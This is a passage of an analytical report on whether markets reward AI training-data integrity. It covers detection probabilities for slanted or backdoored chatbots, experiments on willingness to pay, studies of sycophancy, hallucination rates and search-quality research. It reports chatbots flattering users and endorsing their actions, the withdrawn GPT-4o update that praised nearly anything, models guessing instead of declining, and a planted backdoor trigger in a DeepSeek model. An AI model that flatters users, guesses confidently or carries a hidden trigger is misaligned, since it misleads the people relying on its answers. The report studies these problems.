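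Deliberate campaigns can corrupt a chatbot's answers by more than one route at once. Axios' *Russian disinformation floods AI chatbots, study finds* (2025) reports that the pro-Kremlin Pravda network published more than 3.6 million articles in a year. The articles fill the search results that chatbots use while answering, and they also reach the web crawlers that gather pages for training. A chatbot that repeats one of the network's claims may have got it from either source.

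| Source of the wrong answer | Evidence that would identify it | Who could have that evidence |
|---|---|---|
| A web page fetched while answering | The list of fetched pages, or the answer to the same question with web access off | The provider, and users if the product shows its sources or has a switch |
| A planted document in the training data | The document, its author's purpose, and its effect on the model | The provider, if it kept good records |
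| An honest mistake in the training data | The mistaken document and its effect on the model | The provider, if it kept good records |
| A guess | Often, different answers when someone repeats the question | Any patient user |
| The provider's hidden instructions | The instructions | The provider |

Users can sometimes recognise that an answer came from a fetched page or is a guess, but they can't tell whether an error came from a planted document or an honest mistake. The provider may not be able to either, since the same false sentence can be written to deceive or by mistake. Companies also have some freedom in how they explain errors. When the French newspaper *Les Echos* found that Mistral's chatbot repeated false information about France, Mistral pointed to a difference between assistants with and without web search, according to Euronews (2025).

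### How likely detection is

Nobody has measured the probability that buyers detect a failure in a given month, so any range for it is a judgement. A failure counts as detected once buyers know of it, whether or not they learn its cause.

For a broad slant on a subject that testers monitor, such as elections or state propaganda, a 5 to 20 percent chance of detection each month seems reasonable. Testers published at least five studies of chatbots and false claims between May and August 2026, which supports a high estimate. But each study covers few claims, and chatbots already fail about a quarter of the time on some of these tests. With 30 questions per chatbot, as in NPR's test, chance can easily move a result by 8 percentage points in either direction, enough to hide a modest slant. On a subject that nobody tests, detection depends on users, and the weak reactions that Velez and colleagues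 recorded suggest a monthly chance nearer 1 percent.

Triggered behaviour is much harder to find. Banerjee and Aarne describe one case outside the laboratory, a backdoor in DeepSeek's model, but the public account comes partly from Pliny the Liberator, who planted it. The case is therefore weak evidence of whether anyone else would have found it. A 1 percent chance of discovery each month is plausible if the trigger arises often, the damage is visible and several victims can trace it to the same model. A careful attacker would avoid all three conditions, which makes 0.01 percent or less more realistic.

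The margins below use the same invented figures as before: a saving of $0.10 per user per month and interest of 1 percent a month. They also assume that 5 percent of users leave after a failure becomes known.

| Kind of corruption | Monthly detection probability | Chance of detection within a year | Monthly margin needed per user |
|---|---|---|---|
| Broad slant on a subject that testers watch | 5–20% | 46–93% | $0.10–$0.40 |
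| Broad slant on a subject that nobody tests | About 1% | 11% | $2 |
| Triggered behaviour | 0.01–1% | 0.1–11% | $2–$200 |

These margins are probably too low for a broad slant, because audits also flag providers whose training data is sound but whose chatbots fetch bad web pages or repeat honest mistakes.

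## What chatbot users pay for and prefer

Exposing a provider's training data problems costs it money only if users care enough to pay more for a careful provider or leave a careless one. Researchers have begun to measure what people value in a chatbot by offering them hypothetical products or observing them use real ones. Training data integrity hardly appears in this research, so the evidence on how much users value it is indirect.

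### What people say they would pay

In a choice experiment, people choose between products whose features vary, and researchers use their choices to estimate how much they value each feature. Wang, Min and colleagues (2025), in *Women’s Preferences and Willingness to Pay for AI Chatbots in Women’s Health*, ran one with 957 women at a hospital in Hebei, China. Each woman chose one or neither from each of seven pairs of imaginary health chatbots. The chatbots differed in accuracy, how practical and readable their answers were, which subjects they covered, whether the service collected users' questions and answers, and price, which ranged from nothing to ¥20 (about $2.80) a month.

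The researchers estimated how much each extra yuan put people off, and then expressed the appeal of the other features in yuan.

| Feature | Compared with | Value per month |
|---|---|---|
| 70 percent accuracy | 60 percent | ¥5.92 ($0.84) |
| 80 percent accuracy | 60 percent | ¥5.39 ($0.76) |
| 90 percent accuracy | 60 percent | ¥6.72 ($0.95) |
| 100 percent accuracy | 60 percent | ¥9.92 ($1.40) |
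| Very easy to understand | Harder to understand | ¥9.57 ($1.35) |
| Very practical | Very impractical | ¥11.45 ($1.62) |
| No collection of questions and answers | Collection | ¥0.84 ($0.12), possibly zero |

The women valued an increase in accuracy from 60 to 70 percent at nearly ¥6. Going from 70 to 90 percent added less than ¥1, which could be chance, and going from 90 to 100 percent added another ¥3. The last step may have been worth more because nobody needs to check a chatbot that is never wrong, but no real chatbot is perfectly accurate. The interval printed beside the ¥9.92 estimate repeats the one for readability, probably by mistake. The underlying figures imply a range of roughly ¥7 to ¥13.

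Over its full ¥20 range, cost had more influence on the women's choices than any other feature in Wang and colleagues' study, and about twice as much as accuracy. Wang and colleagues conclude that cost mattered little, at 2.5 percent of the total influence, but they measured cost by the effect of a single yuan and every other feature by its whole range. By their estimates, a free chatbot that was wrong four times in ten appealed to the women about as much as one that was always right and cost ¥10 a month.

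Between 60 and 100 percent, each percentage point of accuracy was worth about 3.5 US cents a month on average. If integrity work cost ten cents per user per month, it would have to raise accuracy by about three points to pay for itself. Removing a heavy slant from a health chatbot might do that, but removing a backdoor that affects one answer in a billion would not change measured accuracy, so someone who pays only for accuracy would pay nothing extra for it. People might still pay to avoid a rare disaster, as they do when they buy insurance, but the women in Hebei were not offered that choice.

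The survey also asked only about hypothetical products, and people often overstate what they would pay when they don't actually have to. The women were gynaecology patients, who had more reason than most people to want good medical answers. The survey began three weeks after OpenAI released ChatGPT, so probably few of them had used a modern chatbot.

Ash, Capozza and Galletta (2026), in *Demand for Conversational AI*, studied a broader set of uses by presenting 1,989 people in the United States with imaginary chatbots for administrative help, study support, wellness advice, friendship or romance. Interest depended most on the chatbot's purpose, and was highest for practical uses and lowest for romance. Making the chatbot free raised interest sharply, but less for companions, which the economists attribute to stigma. Respondents expected other people to be more interested than they were, and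 this gap was largest for the purposes they liked least. Privacy and personalisation changed demand, while the form of interaction did not. The abstract reports no effect for accuracy, the sources behind the answers or the quality of the training data.

The effect of privacy is mildly encouraging for integrity. Users can't see how a company handles their conversations or what is in its training data, yet a stated difference in privacy changed what these Americans chose. In Hebei, a promise not to collect questions and answers made no clear difference. Even where such a feature matters, respondents are reacting to the researchers' description, which they have no reason to doubt. A company would have to persuade customers that its own claim was true.

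More evidence should come from *Consumer Choices over AI Assistant Services*, a registered experiment in which American adults choose between AI assistants or reject them all. It is meant to estimate willingness to pay, the most a buyer would give, for particular features. The listed examples are price, performance, access conditions and whether a public body provides the service, but not data quality.

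### A market with a hidden data-quality score

Erlei and colleagues came closer to the problem of training data by building a small market in which data quality was one of the hidden features. They recruited 330 people online and gave each of them 30 decisions. Ten were about whether a skin image showed cancer, ten about whether to approve a loan, and ten about whether a hotel review was genuine. For each decision, participants could answer themselves or hand it to one of ten simulated AI systems. A correct answer earned 30 coins, worth about ten pence.

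Good systems were right 90 percent of the time and bad ones 15 percent. The researchers assumed from earlier studies that people working alone would be right about 55 percent of the time, so they would do much better by relying on a good system and much worse by relying on a bad one. Each system had an accuracy score from outside tests and a data-quality score, which represented how well it would handle new cases. All the good systems scored high on both. All the bad ones scored low on data quality, but a third of them still scored high on accuracy. The researchers reason that a system trained on biased or unrepresentative data can still do well on a familiar test.

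The experiment varied how many of the ten systems were bad (three, six or nine) and how much participants could see. Some saw only the systems' names, and others also saw the accuracy scores. A separate group of 30, facing nine bad systems, saw both scores. The pool changed after every decision, so nobody could find a good system and stay with it. This is more like a market in which people meet unfamiliar AI inside many products than the market for general chatbots, where someone may use the same assistant every day.

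Participants who saw only names learned after each decision whether it was right, but they kept overestimating the number of bad systems when it was low and underestimating it when it was high. As a result, they used the AI too little when most systems were good and too much when most were bad.

Accuracy scores helped, but they helped less as bad systems became more common. The two middle columns below follow from the experiment's design, and the last column gives the measured gain over seeing only names.

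| Bad systems | Chance that a randomly chosen system is right | Same chance, given a high accuracy score | Gain per ten decisions from showing accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 of 10 | 68% | 81% | 36.4 coins |
| 6 of 10 | 45% | 65% | 23.8 coins |
| 9 of 10 | 23% | 34% | 8.0 coins, possibly zero |

In the first two markets, the gains were about 1.2 and 0.8 extra correct answers in every ten. Participants who could see accuracy did not delegate decisions more often, but they chose bad systems less often. The gain was large enough to offset a doubling of the number of bad systems from three to six. With nine bad systems, three of the four systems with high accuracy scores were bad. A participant who understood the odds would have decided alone, but many kept using the systems.

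The group that saw both scores could identify the one good system with certainty, and they earned 91.4 coins more per ten decisions than people who saw only names. Even so, they handed over only 57.7 percent of their decisions. Over the whole experiment, they earned on average 147 coins less than the roughly 810 they would have earned by always using the good system. Erlei and colleagues suggest that people were overconfident, wanted to stay in control or still distrusted the AI. If the same holds for real products, a provider that could prove its quality beyond doubt would still win less business than its quality justified. However, the group had only 30 members, and the researchers tested full information only in the market with nine bad systems.

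These results do not show how much participants would pay for data quality. With nine bad systems, participants who saw both scores earned about 83 coins (roughly 28 pence) more per ten decisions than those who saw accuracy alone, but they might have paid more or less than that for the extra information. Using any system meant giving up the same thing, the chance to answer the question oneself, so participants never had to weigh better data against a higher price. They also never saw a data-quality score without an accuracy score, and since no system combined good data with low accuracy, they never had to trade one for the other.

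The score also described a fault much easier to notice than a loss of integrity. Poor data made a system wrong 85 percent of the time, and participants saw the mistakes straight away. They could have used a backdoored model for all 30 decisions without losing any coins. The researchers acknowledge that users might underestimate the risk of a hidden safety or robustness fault even with full information.

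An experiment could measure how much users would pay for training data integrity by having participants spend their own money on chatbots with equally good answers. The chatbots would differ only in price and in a credible account of where the training data came from and who had checked it. The result would probably depend heavily on the wording, because "audited data sources" leaves buyers to work out the benefit that "protected against tampering" describes.

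### Accuracy against agreement

Users may also prefer sycophancy, a chatbot's tendency to agree with or flatter them at the expense of accuracy. Sycophancy is a separate fault from poor training data integrity, since a model can learn flattery from authentic, well-documented data. But if users reward agreement, they are a poor check on other faults that make answers pleasant but wrong. Providers also train their models on people's ratings, so a preference for agreement becomes part of the training data.

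Cheng, Lee and colleagues found in *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (*Science*, 2026) that users prefer chatbots that take their side. They first compared 11 leading models with human advisers, and the models endorsed users' actions 49 percent more often. They then ran three experiments with 2,405 people. In the most realistic, 800 participants spent eight rounds discussing a real conflict from their own lives with a chatbot that either took their side or did not.

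People who used the agreeable chatbot rated the quality of its answers 0.46 points higher on a seven-point scale. They also trusted it more and rated their likelihood of using it again 0.61 points higher, an increase of 13 percent. They felt surer that they had been in the right and were less willing to apologise or make amends. Two further experiments, in which participants read advice about somebody else's dilemma and imagined it was their own, had similar results. Cheng and colleagues conclude that developers have little reason to make their products less sycophantic, because the harmful feature also brings people back.

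An earlier version of the paper, by Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2025), reports that people in the agreeable group called the chatbot objective or fair about as often as people in the other group. Participants therefore did not seem to think they were choosing between honesty and comfort. A preference for agreement can feel like a preference for accuracy, at least on questions that have no answer to look up.

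Conlon and Schwardmann reached a different result in *AI Sycophancy and Decisions* (2026). In March 2026 they gave 1,510 Americans ten decisions each from a set of 30, such as how to invest money, how to estimate a tax bill or how much to give a stranger. Participants first said which way they were leaning. They then talked to an ordinary chatbot about some decisions, to one instructed to make them feel confident in their leaning about others, and to no chatbot about the rest. In the ordinary conversations, 62 percent of the chatbot's arguments supported the participant's leaning, compared with 77 percent when it had the extra instructions.

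The more sycophantic chatbot was slightly less popular. Participants rated it 0.07 points less useful on a five-point scale and 0.03 points less enjoyable. They were also 1.5 percentage points less likely to ask for the same chatbot again, although this difference could be due to chance. The researchers acted on this choice for 1 percent of participants, so it had a small real consequence, unlike the intentions Cheng and colleagues recorded.

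The two results look contradictory mainly because the experiments compared different chatbots. In the earlier version of their paper, Cheng and colleagues explain that they told one chatbot to treat the user's behaviour as reasonable and justified, and the other to treat it as unreasonable and morally unacceptable. The first endorsed people about as often as commercial products do, so the experiment compared normal agreement with steady disapproval. Conlon and Schwardmann compared normal agreement with a higher level of agreement.

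| | Cheng and colleagues | Conlon and Schwardmann |
|---|---|---|
| Less agreeable chatbot | Disapproved of the user's behaviour | About as agreeable as products on the market |
| More agreeable chatbot | About as agreeable as products on the market | More agreeable than any of 102 models tested |
| Subject | A personal conflict | Decisions about money, puzzles, policy and fairness |
| Which one users preferred | The more agreeable one | The less agreeable one, by a little |

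Both results could hold if people like a chatbot to take their side up to roughly the level of today's products and gain nothing from more. Conlon and Schwardmann suggest that companies may already have found that level. They sent the opening messages from their study's conversations to 102 other models from 17 companies. Every model gave more supporting than opposing arguments, but there was no trend towards more sycophancy since 2024.

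What people want from a chatbot probably also depends on the subject. Someone describing a quarrel with a relative may want sympathy, while someone estimating a tax bill wants the right number. On the tasks that had a correct answer, the more sycophantic chatbot gave that answer less often and stated fewer facts overall, which may explain why people found it less useful. Participants also asked for a chatbot's help more often on those tasks than on moral questions. These results are some of the better evidence that people want accuracy from a chatbot when accuracy is useful to them.

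Conlon and Schwardmann randomly gave participants either GPT-4o or the much newer GPT-5.2 without telling them which. People rated the newer model 0.18 points more useful and were between five and six percentage points more likely to want it again. If users barely distinguish two unlabeled models that are more than a year apart, they are unlikely to notice a modest difference in how carefully the training data was handled.

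Neither experiment tested a chatbot that was more candid than today's products but still fair to the user, so it is unclear how many users a provider would lose by flattering them less. Cheng and colleagues found that participants often interpreted neutral replies as approval, which makes a candid but fair chatbot hard to design.

OpenAI accidentally tested how much praise users would accept when it updated GPT-4o, then the standard model in ChatGPT, in April 2025. Within days, users complained that the chatbot praised almost anything they wrote, and OpenAI withdrew the update. It later explained that it had started using thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings as an extra training signal, and that people in small trials had seemed to like the new version. The model that Cheng and colleagues adapted for their experiments predates the update, so the update did not affect their findings.

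The rollback is evidence that users can force a quick change when a fault appears in every conversation and everyone can recognise it. It is weaker evidence about switching providers, because OpenAI responded to complaints before users had much time to leave. Trial ratings had also favoured the version that OpenAI later withdrew. Users may approve of each flattering answer but dislike the product as a whole, so a company that relies on ratings of individual answers can misjudge its customers. Ratings could mislead a company about slanted training data in the same way if the raters liked the slant.

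### Guessing rates and market position

Real products offer a check on these experiments. If buyers strongly valued reliability, they would probably favour models that decline to answer when unsure over models that guess. Artificial Analysis, an independent firm that tests AI models, measures this with a test called AA-Omniscience. The test's "hallucination rate" is the number of wrong answers as a share of all the questions a model doesn't answer correctly, including those it declines to answer.

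The rates differ greatly between leading companies. In *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (November 2026), Artificial Analysis reported a rate of 59 percent for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra at its highest effort setting. In *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1* (October 2026), Artificial Analysis reported 50 percent for Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5, also at its highest setting. It also reported 11 percent for Google's Gemini 4 Carbon at a high setting and 4 percent for the earlier Gemini 4 Argon.

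Market position does not follow this order. Conlon and Schwardmann cite a billion weekly users for ChatGPT in 2026 and hundreds of millions for several rivals. The company with the largest chatbot audience also makes the model that guessed most in these tests. That is weak evidence that users don't care about guessing, because ChatGPT gained its audience before Astra came out in mid-November, and most of its users probably don't run the model at its highest setting. They may also have chosen ChatGPT because it was the first chatbot they tried or because colleagues use it.

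A sensible buyer may also choose a model that guesses often. For example, one model might know the answers to 60 questions in 100 and guess on 59 percent of the rest, giving 60 right answers and about 24 wrong ones. Another might know 40 answers and guess on 11 percent of the rest, giving 40 right answers and about 7 wrong ones. The first model gives 20 more right answers and 17 more wrong ones. Users who can't tell which answers are wrong should prefer the second model only if a wrong answer harms them more than about 1.2 times as much as a right one helps them. That is probably true for a pharmacist checking a dose, but it might not be for someone settling an argument about football.

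Google's models show the same trade-off. Gemini 4 Carbon guessed nearly three times as often as the older Argon, but it scored nine points higher on Artificial Analysis's overall index and ranked first. A buyer who looks only at the ranking would see an improvement and miss the increase in guessing.

It is hard to tell from prices how much people would pay for reliability, because companies rarely sell it separately. Subscription revenue shows that subscribers find the whole package worth its price, but not how much of that price they would pay for fewer errors. The strong preference for free products in the surveys by Wang and colleagues and Ash and colleagues suggests that many people would accept a less reliable chatbot to avoid paying. Business customers who pay by volume give a clearer signal when they choose a slower, more expensive setting for the same model, because they are paying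 at least partly for better answers.

A more direct test would track whether users switch chatbots after learning how often each available one guesses. It would still measure demand for reliability rather than training data integrity, because how often a chatbot guesses depends largely on how its developer trained it to handle uncertainty.

Users would also need to see the information when they choose. In the lemons experiment, participants could hover the pointer to see each system's accuracy score just before they picked one. A chatbot user would have to find the testing firm's website, work out which model and setting the app uses, and understand what the rate measures.

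## How search users respond to quality

Evidence from web search shows more directly than chatbot surveys whether people leave a product when it gets worse, because economists, and Google itself, have deliberately degraded search results and measured the effect. Searching is free, and changing the default engine takes a minute or two. Google handles about 90 percent of searches worldwide. The company attributes this share to the quality of its results, while competition authorities attribute much of it to contracts that make Google the default engine in browsers and phones.

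### Paying Google users to try Bing

In *Sources of Market Power in Web Search* (2026), Allcott, Castillo and colleagues tested these explanations in a field experiment. In spring 2024 they recruited 2,354 American desktop users through an online survey panel and had them install a browser extension that recorded which search engine they used. The analysis covers the 1,461 who had regularly used one engine beforehand and kept the extension for two months. Of these, 96 percent used Google. Microsoft supplied some of the study's data, and one of the economists has consulted for Google in litigation.

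The economists randomly divided the Google users into four groups. The control group learned how to change browser bookmarks. The "active choice" group had to say which search engine they wanted and then received instructions for setting it. A third group could earn $10 by using Bing for two days and was not asked about its choice afterward. The largest group could earn $1, $10 or $25 by using Bing for two weeks and then had to choose an engine without any payment.

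| Group of Google users | Bing's share of searches during the paid period | Bing's share at the end |
|---|---|---|
| Control | No payment | About 1% |
| Active choice | No payment | 2.5% |
| Two paid weeks, then a choice | 60% | 22% |
| Two paid days, then left alone | 73% | About 40% |

Averaged over the whole experiment, having to choose a search engine raised Bing's share from 0.7 to 1.9 percent. Using Bing made a much larger difference, as 33 percent of the people who switched to it for $10 kept it after the payment ended. They had rated Bing well below Google at the start, and two weeks of use closed about a third of the gap. In an exit survey of people who chose to keep Bing, 66 percent said it was better than they had expected and 57 percent said they had got used to it.

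The economists then estimated a model of demand in which effort, mistaken beliefs about the rival's quality, and inattention could keep users from switching. They valued the effort at less than one cent. Inattention mattered more, because an estimated 34 percent of users never reconsider the engine their browser came with. This helps explain why Bing kept more of the people who were paid for two days than of those who later had to choose. Of the two-day group who stayed with Bing, 42 percent said they had forgotten to switch back or found it too much effort.

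Mistaken beliefs mattered because many people were nearly indifferent between Google and Bing. The median Chrome user would need to be paid $3.20 to use Bing for two weeks, and $2.99 after trying it. That 21-cent drop was enough to make many users switch. If all three obstacles disappeared, the model predicts that Bing's share of the American desktop market would rise from 11 to 24 percent, though most people would still prefer Google.

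Allcott and colleagues conclude that search engines are experience goods, so regulators who want more competition should get people to try the alternatives. That remedy would do little for training data integrity, which is a credence good: users can't judge it even after trying a chatbot. Inattention is a problem for any kind of quality. If a third of a chatbot's users never reconsider their choice, at most two-thirds can leave after even a serious failure.

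### Making search results worse

The experiment also tested how people respond to a noticeable drop in quality. For half of the Google users offered $10 to spend two weeks on Bing, the extension secretly reversed the order of the unpaid results on every page. These users clicked the top result on about 8 percent of searches instead of 24 percent, and their opinion of Bing improved by only about 0.16 points on a five-point scale, compared with 0.54 for people who saw the normal order.

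Their choice of search engine changed much less. The reversal cut Bing's share by an estimated 3.4 percentage points, which could be chance, but a loss of 9 points is also consistent with the data. About a third of switchers normally stayed with Bing, so a loss of 3.4 points means the bad results drove away roughly one in ten of those who would have stayed, and a loss of 9 points would mean about one in four. In the model, the estimated damage is 2 cents per user over two weeks, or about 4 cents a month, with an upper limit of about 28 cents. The central estimate is less than the ten cents a month that integrity work costs in the earlier invented examples.

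Google ran a larger test on its own users in 2020. The test became public in *United States v. Google*, the antitrust case in which a judge ruled that Google had illegally maintained a monopoly. According to the US District Court for the District of Columbia's *Memorandum Opinion* (2024), Google degraded major parts of its ranking system for about three months, and quality fell by one point on its internal scale. Pandu Nayak, a Google search executive, testified that removing Wikipedia from the search index would lower quality by about half a point.

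Google's worldwide search revenue fell by between 0.66 and 0.99 percent. The court found that "a significant quality depreciation" would not cause "a significant loss of revenues", and treated the ability to lower quality without fear of losing customers as evidence of monopoly power. In its legal analysis, the court wrote that Google would not lose search revenue, although the figures showed a loss. Nayak cautioned against extrapolating the result linearly because much larger cuts in quality might drive away many more users. Google also maintained that dissatisfied users would look elsewhere for information, but acknowledged that it did not consider whether a change would send them to any specific rival.

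The study measured revenue, which can stay steady while the product gets worse for users. About 80 percent of Google's searches have no commercial purpose and carry no ads, so bad answers to them cost Google nothing unless people search less. Bad results can also increase ad revenue for a time. When Allcott and colleagues reversed the order of Bing's results, the ad click rate roughly doubled, from 1.7 to 3.6 percent.

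A loss of 0.66 to 0.99 percent would still cost Google between $1 billion and $1.4 billion a year, since its search advertising brought in more than $146 billion in 2021. If neglecting training data cost a provider that much, it would easily justify the hypothetical $120 million integrity programme. Corrupted data would probably cost less, because it would be harder for users to notice than the drop in Google's search quality was.

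Google's own estimates suggest that being the default search engine affects its income far more than a moderate change in quality does. In 2020 it projected that if it lost that position on Apple devices, it would lose 60 to 80 percent of its searches on iPhones and iPads and between $28.2 billion and $32.7 billion in net revenue. Chatbot users may be less tied to one product because they can choose from several of similar quality.

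### Search engines that sell quality or privacy

Neeva, founded by former Google executive Sridhar Ramaswamy, offered an ad-free search engine by subscription. By 2022 it was answering about 60 percent of searches with its own technology and using Bing's results for the rest. It shut down the search engine in May 2023, and the data company Snowflake bought Neeva.

In the antitrust case, Google blamed Neeva's failure on the decision to charge. Ramaswamy said Neeva failed because it could not become even an optional default in the major browsers, so too few people got into the habit of using it. The US District Court for the District of Columbia called Google's explanation "not the full story" and found that the lack of access had contributed significantly. The court was deciding whether Google's contracts kept rivals out, so it did not need to estimate how many people would have paid for Neeva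 if they had tried it.

Kagi, another search engine without advertising, is still growing. Kagi says it had 20,000 paying members in January 2024 and passed 50,000 in June 2025, when it published *More than 50,000 reasons we keep building*. Its home page, *Better search results. No ads*, now advertises more than 75,000 members "who pay to escape manipulated results". Kagi's *Pricing* lists unlimited search for teams at $10 per person per month and a plan with more advanced AI at $25. A journalist in 404 Media's *Friendship ended with Google now Kagi is my best friend* pays $10 a month.

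If each of 75,000 members paid $10 a month, Kagi would earn about $9 million a year. The court's opinion quotes an estimate that developing a world-class search engine costs at least $2 billion to $4 billion a year. Covering $2 billion at Kagi's price would take almost 17 million subscribers. Kagi avoids most of that cost by combining and re-ranking results from other search engines, so its customers are not paying for an independent index of the web.

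The subscriber numbers do not measure how much those customers value protection from manipulation, because the subscription also includes an AI assistant and the ability to block or promote particular websites. The Bing experiment suggests that removing advertisements alone may be worth little to users. The extension hid most of Bing's advertisements for half of the people offered $10, and that half was no more likely to stay with Bing. Participants had said Bing had too many advertisements, but the model's estimate of the value of removing them was slightly negative, and the true value could be zero. People who pay for Kagi probably dislike advertising more than most search users do.

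Some of Kagi's difficulty is getting people to try it. It does not advertise and relies on word of mouth. In November 2026 it began letting anyone make 50 searches without an account, because members had found it hard to recommend an engine their friends could not try, according to Kagi's *Changelog* (2026). Kagi has also offered 90 days of its standard plan for free. Faster growth after these changes would support the view that too few people trying Kagi, rather than a lack of demand, has held it back.

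AI subscriptions may now also be reducing demand for paid search. In *Die Aboverlängerung für Kagi steht an*, the German blogger alexolma (2026) reports going from about 600 Kagi searches a month to about ten a day, or roughly 300 a month. The blogger writes that an AI subscription makes Kagi feel less valuable even though it is no worse, and admits to not being able to judge the quality of rivals such as DuckDuckGo.

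DuckDuckGo is a useful comparison because it is free. Since 2008 it has promoted itself on privacy, which, like training data integrity, users have to take largely on trust, but it had only about 2 percent of American searches in 2020. In a Google survey, 74 percent of respondents wanted the company to keep their data for less than a year. Google chose 18 months, and DuckDuckGo's small share suggests that few of them left Google as a result. The US District Court for the District of Columbia thought users might be willing to give up some privacy for better search. DuckDuckGo also lacked default placement on most devices and took its search results from Microsoft, so its small share does not prove that people are indifferent to privacy.

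Price probably keeps most people from using paid search, and many of those who might pay never try it, so they don't find out what they would be getting. A free trial can solve that second problem for a search engine with better results, because people can see the improvement.

### What AI summaries have changed

Google's AI summaries, called AI Overviews, have changed how people use search without any visible loss of users. *Investigating Click Behaviors On Google Search Result Pages* (2026) used browsing records from a panel of Americans in spring 2025. About 18 percent of their Google searches produced a summary. People clicked a search result on 8 percent of visits to pages with a summary, compared with 15 percent of visits to pages without one. They very rarely clicked the sources cited in the summary.

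The comparison cannot show that summaries caused the drop in clicks, because Google may display them for questions that need fewer clicks anyway. When the Pew Research Center first published the figures in 2025, Google told Search Engine Land that the study used "a flawed methodology" and an unrepresentative set of searches (*Google's AI Overviews are hurting clicks*, 2025).

Agarwal and Sen (2026), in *AI Summaries and Online Search Behavior*, avoid the first problem with an experiment in which a browser extension hid the summaries from some randomly chosen users and left them in place for others. They observed more than 1,000 people for two weeks in early 2026 and reported the results in ProMarket. When a summary appeared, clicks on unpaid results fell by 39.8 percent and searches that ended without any click rose by 34.5 percent. Users searched Google about as often with or without the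 summaries, which also did not affect clicks on advertisements.

Google's AI summaries did not make people measurably happier with search, according to MediaCat's *Study*. PPC Land's *Researchers find Google AI Overviews cut publisher clicks* reports that the website visits the summaries displaced were about as worthwhile as others. The extra visits people made when the summaries were hidden lasted about as long as other visits, and people were no more likely to go straight back to the results page. As many as 68 percent of American Google searches ended without a click to a website in the first four months of 2026, according to an analysis reported by UCLA Anderson Review.

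In May 2024, soon after Google introduced the summaries across the United States, users complained publicly about errors, sharing screenshots of answers that recommended putting glue on pizza and eating rocks. Google then restricted when summaries appeared. Those errors were obvious, but false political claims are harder to recognise, and in NPR's July 2026 test, search summaries debunked them less reliably than chatbots did. In Agarwal and Sen's experiment, users who saw the summaries did not search less than those who didn't, though two weeks may be too short to show whether errors drive people away.

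### Why users reward relevance more than honesty

Users influence search quality even if they never switch engines, because search companies learn from what people click. The US District Court for the District of Columbia describes a Google system called Navboost that records which results people choose for each search and uses 13 months of this data to rank pages. Google explained in an internal document, "If a document gets a positive reaction, we figure it is good." A page that doesn't answer the question gets fewer clicks and tends to fall in the ranking.

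The same feedback system has no direct way to penalize a page that is persuasive but false. A reader convinced by a fake news story may stay on the page instead of returning to the results, just as a reader of an accurate story would. User feedback therefore gives a search company a reason to supply relevant pages, but it can also reward manipulative pages that people find satisfying.

AI summaries make user behaviour even harder to interpret. A person who leaves without clicking may have given up or found the answer in the summary. Search engineers call the second case "good abandonment". *Measuring User Success in Randomized Search Experiments* (2026) evaluates a method for estimating how often it happens, using 12 experiments on a search product. In one experiment clicks improved while estimated good abandonment fell, and in another the reverse happened. A better estimate would help a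 company judge relevance, but someone who believes a false summary and stops searching behaves much like someone who received a correct one.

Users may also miss changes far larger than a slant in the results. In a 2015 study described in the court's opinion, Google secretly replaced its own search engine with Bing on the iPhones of 26 people it was interviewing, and 12 of them did not notice.

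## Whether news readers pay for accuracy and provenance

News publishers have long sold accuracy and known sources, and their customers face a problem similar to that of AI customers. Few readers can check a report from a war zone, so they judge the publisher instead. The news market is therefore a guide to whether people reward care they can't observe.

### Demand for fact-checked news

*Do People Demand Fact-Checked News?* (Chopra, Haaland and Roth, 2021) tested demand for a fact-checked newsletter while the US Congress was debating Joe Biden's economic relief plan. The researchers recruited Americans who had voted for Biden, excluded the 44 percent who failed an attention check, and offered the remaining 4,667 a free newsletter with the week's three top stories about the plan. In the main version, the stories came from MSNBC, a liberal television channel. A randomly chosen half learned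 that the researchers would check every story and flag inaccuracies.

Conditions were good for fact-checking to attract subscribers. Among people who weren't offered it, 59 percent expected at least one of the three stories to contain an error, and 95 percent had some trust in the researchers' ability to find errors. People who were offered the checks expected a more accurate newsletter. Yet their sign-up rate was only 1.4 percentage points higher than the 49.7 percent in the other group, a difference that could be due to chance.

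The average combines two opposite reactions. Fact-checking raised sign-ups by 4.5 points among moderate Democrats and lowered them by 6.2 points among those with strong ideological views. Readers who want only accuracy have no reason to turn down the fact-checked version, since they can ignore the flags. The economists infer that the readers with strong views partly wanted the news to confirm what they already thought.

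When the stories came from Fox News, a conservative channel, fact-checking raised sign-ups by 10 percentage points, from 34.3 percent. These Democrats expected 72 percent of the Fox articles to contain an error, compared with 30 percent of MSNBC's. The researchers found errors in about one article in ten from each. Fact-checking raised sign-ups most where readers were most suspicious, although some of them may have just wanted to see Fox corrected. By the same logic, an AI provider would gain little by proving that its training data is sound if its users already assume so, and more if people distrust it.

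### Accuracy against confirmation

In a later study, *The Demand for News*, Chopra, Haaland and Roth (2024) changed what people believed about a newspaper's slant and measured how many still wanted to read it. They used the *Boston Herald*, a paper that few participants knew well. In 2021 the Congressional Budget Office had estimated that a higher minimum wage would lift 900,000 people out of poverty and eliminate 1.4 million jobs. One *Herald* article reported only the lost jobs, and another reported both numbers. The researchers showed participants both estimates, then truthfully told them about one of the two articles. A second experiment used two *Herald* articles about a Republican healthcare plan, one of which left out the estimate that favoured Republicans. In both experiments, participants could then sign up for a free weekly newsletter of *Herald* stories.

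| Voters | Slant of the article | Change in perceived accuracy (standard deviations) | Sign-ups after the balanced article | Change in sign-ups |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Biden | Right | −0.90 | 18.1% | −8.6 points |
| Biden | Left | −0.72 | 18.9% | −2.6 points, possibly zero |
| Trump | Right | −0.17 | 16.2% | +0.5 points, possibly zero |
| Trump | Left | −0.54 | 19.1% | −5.2 points |

All four groups thought the slanted newspaper was less accurate, but only the two groups it was slanted against clearly lost interest in the newsletter. Biden voters noticed the left-wing slant and rated the newspaper much less accurate because of it, yet most of those who would have subscribed still did. No group wanted the newsletter significantly more when the slant favored its side, so accuracy also mattered to some extent.

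The economists assumed that a person's wish to subscribe rises with the newsletter's perceived accuracy and with how closely it seems to share the person's politics. They estimated a weight of 0.241 on accuracy and 0.345 on agreement, so a rise of about 0.7 standard deviations in agreement could offset a fall of one standard deviation in perceived accuracy. The estimates are too imprecise to rule out equal weights. Among Biden voters without a college degree, agreement accounted for almost all of the demand.

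How accurate readers think a source is depends partly on their politics. When the newspaper left out the number that favoured Democrats, Trump voters lowered their accuracy rating by only 0.17 standard deviations, about a fifth of the drop among Biden voters. A reader who cared only about accuracy could therefore stay with a slanted source, believing it was accurate. Users of agreeable chatbots make a similar mistake, calling them objective about as often as users of disapproving chatbots do.

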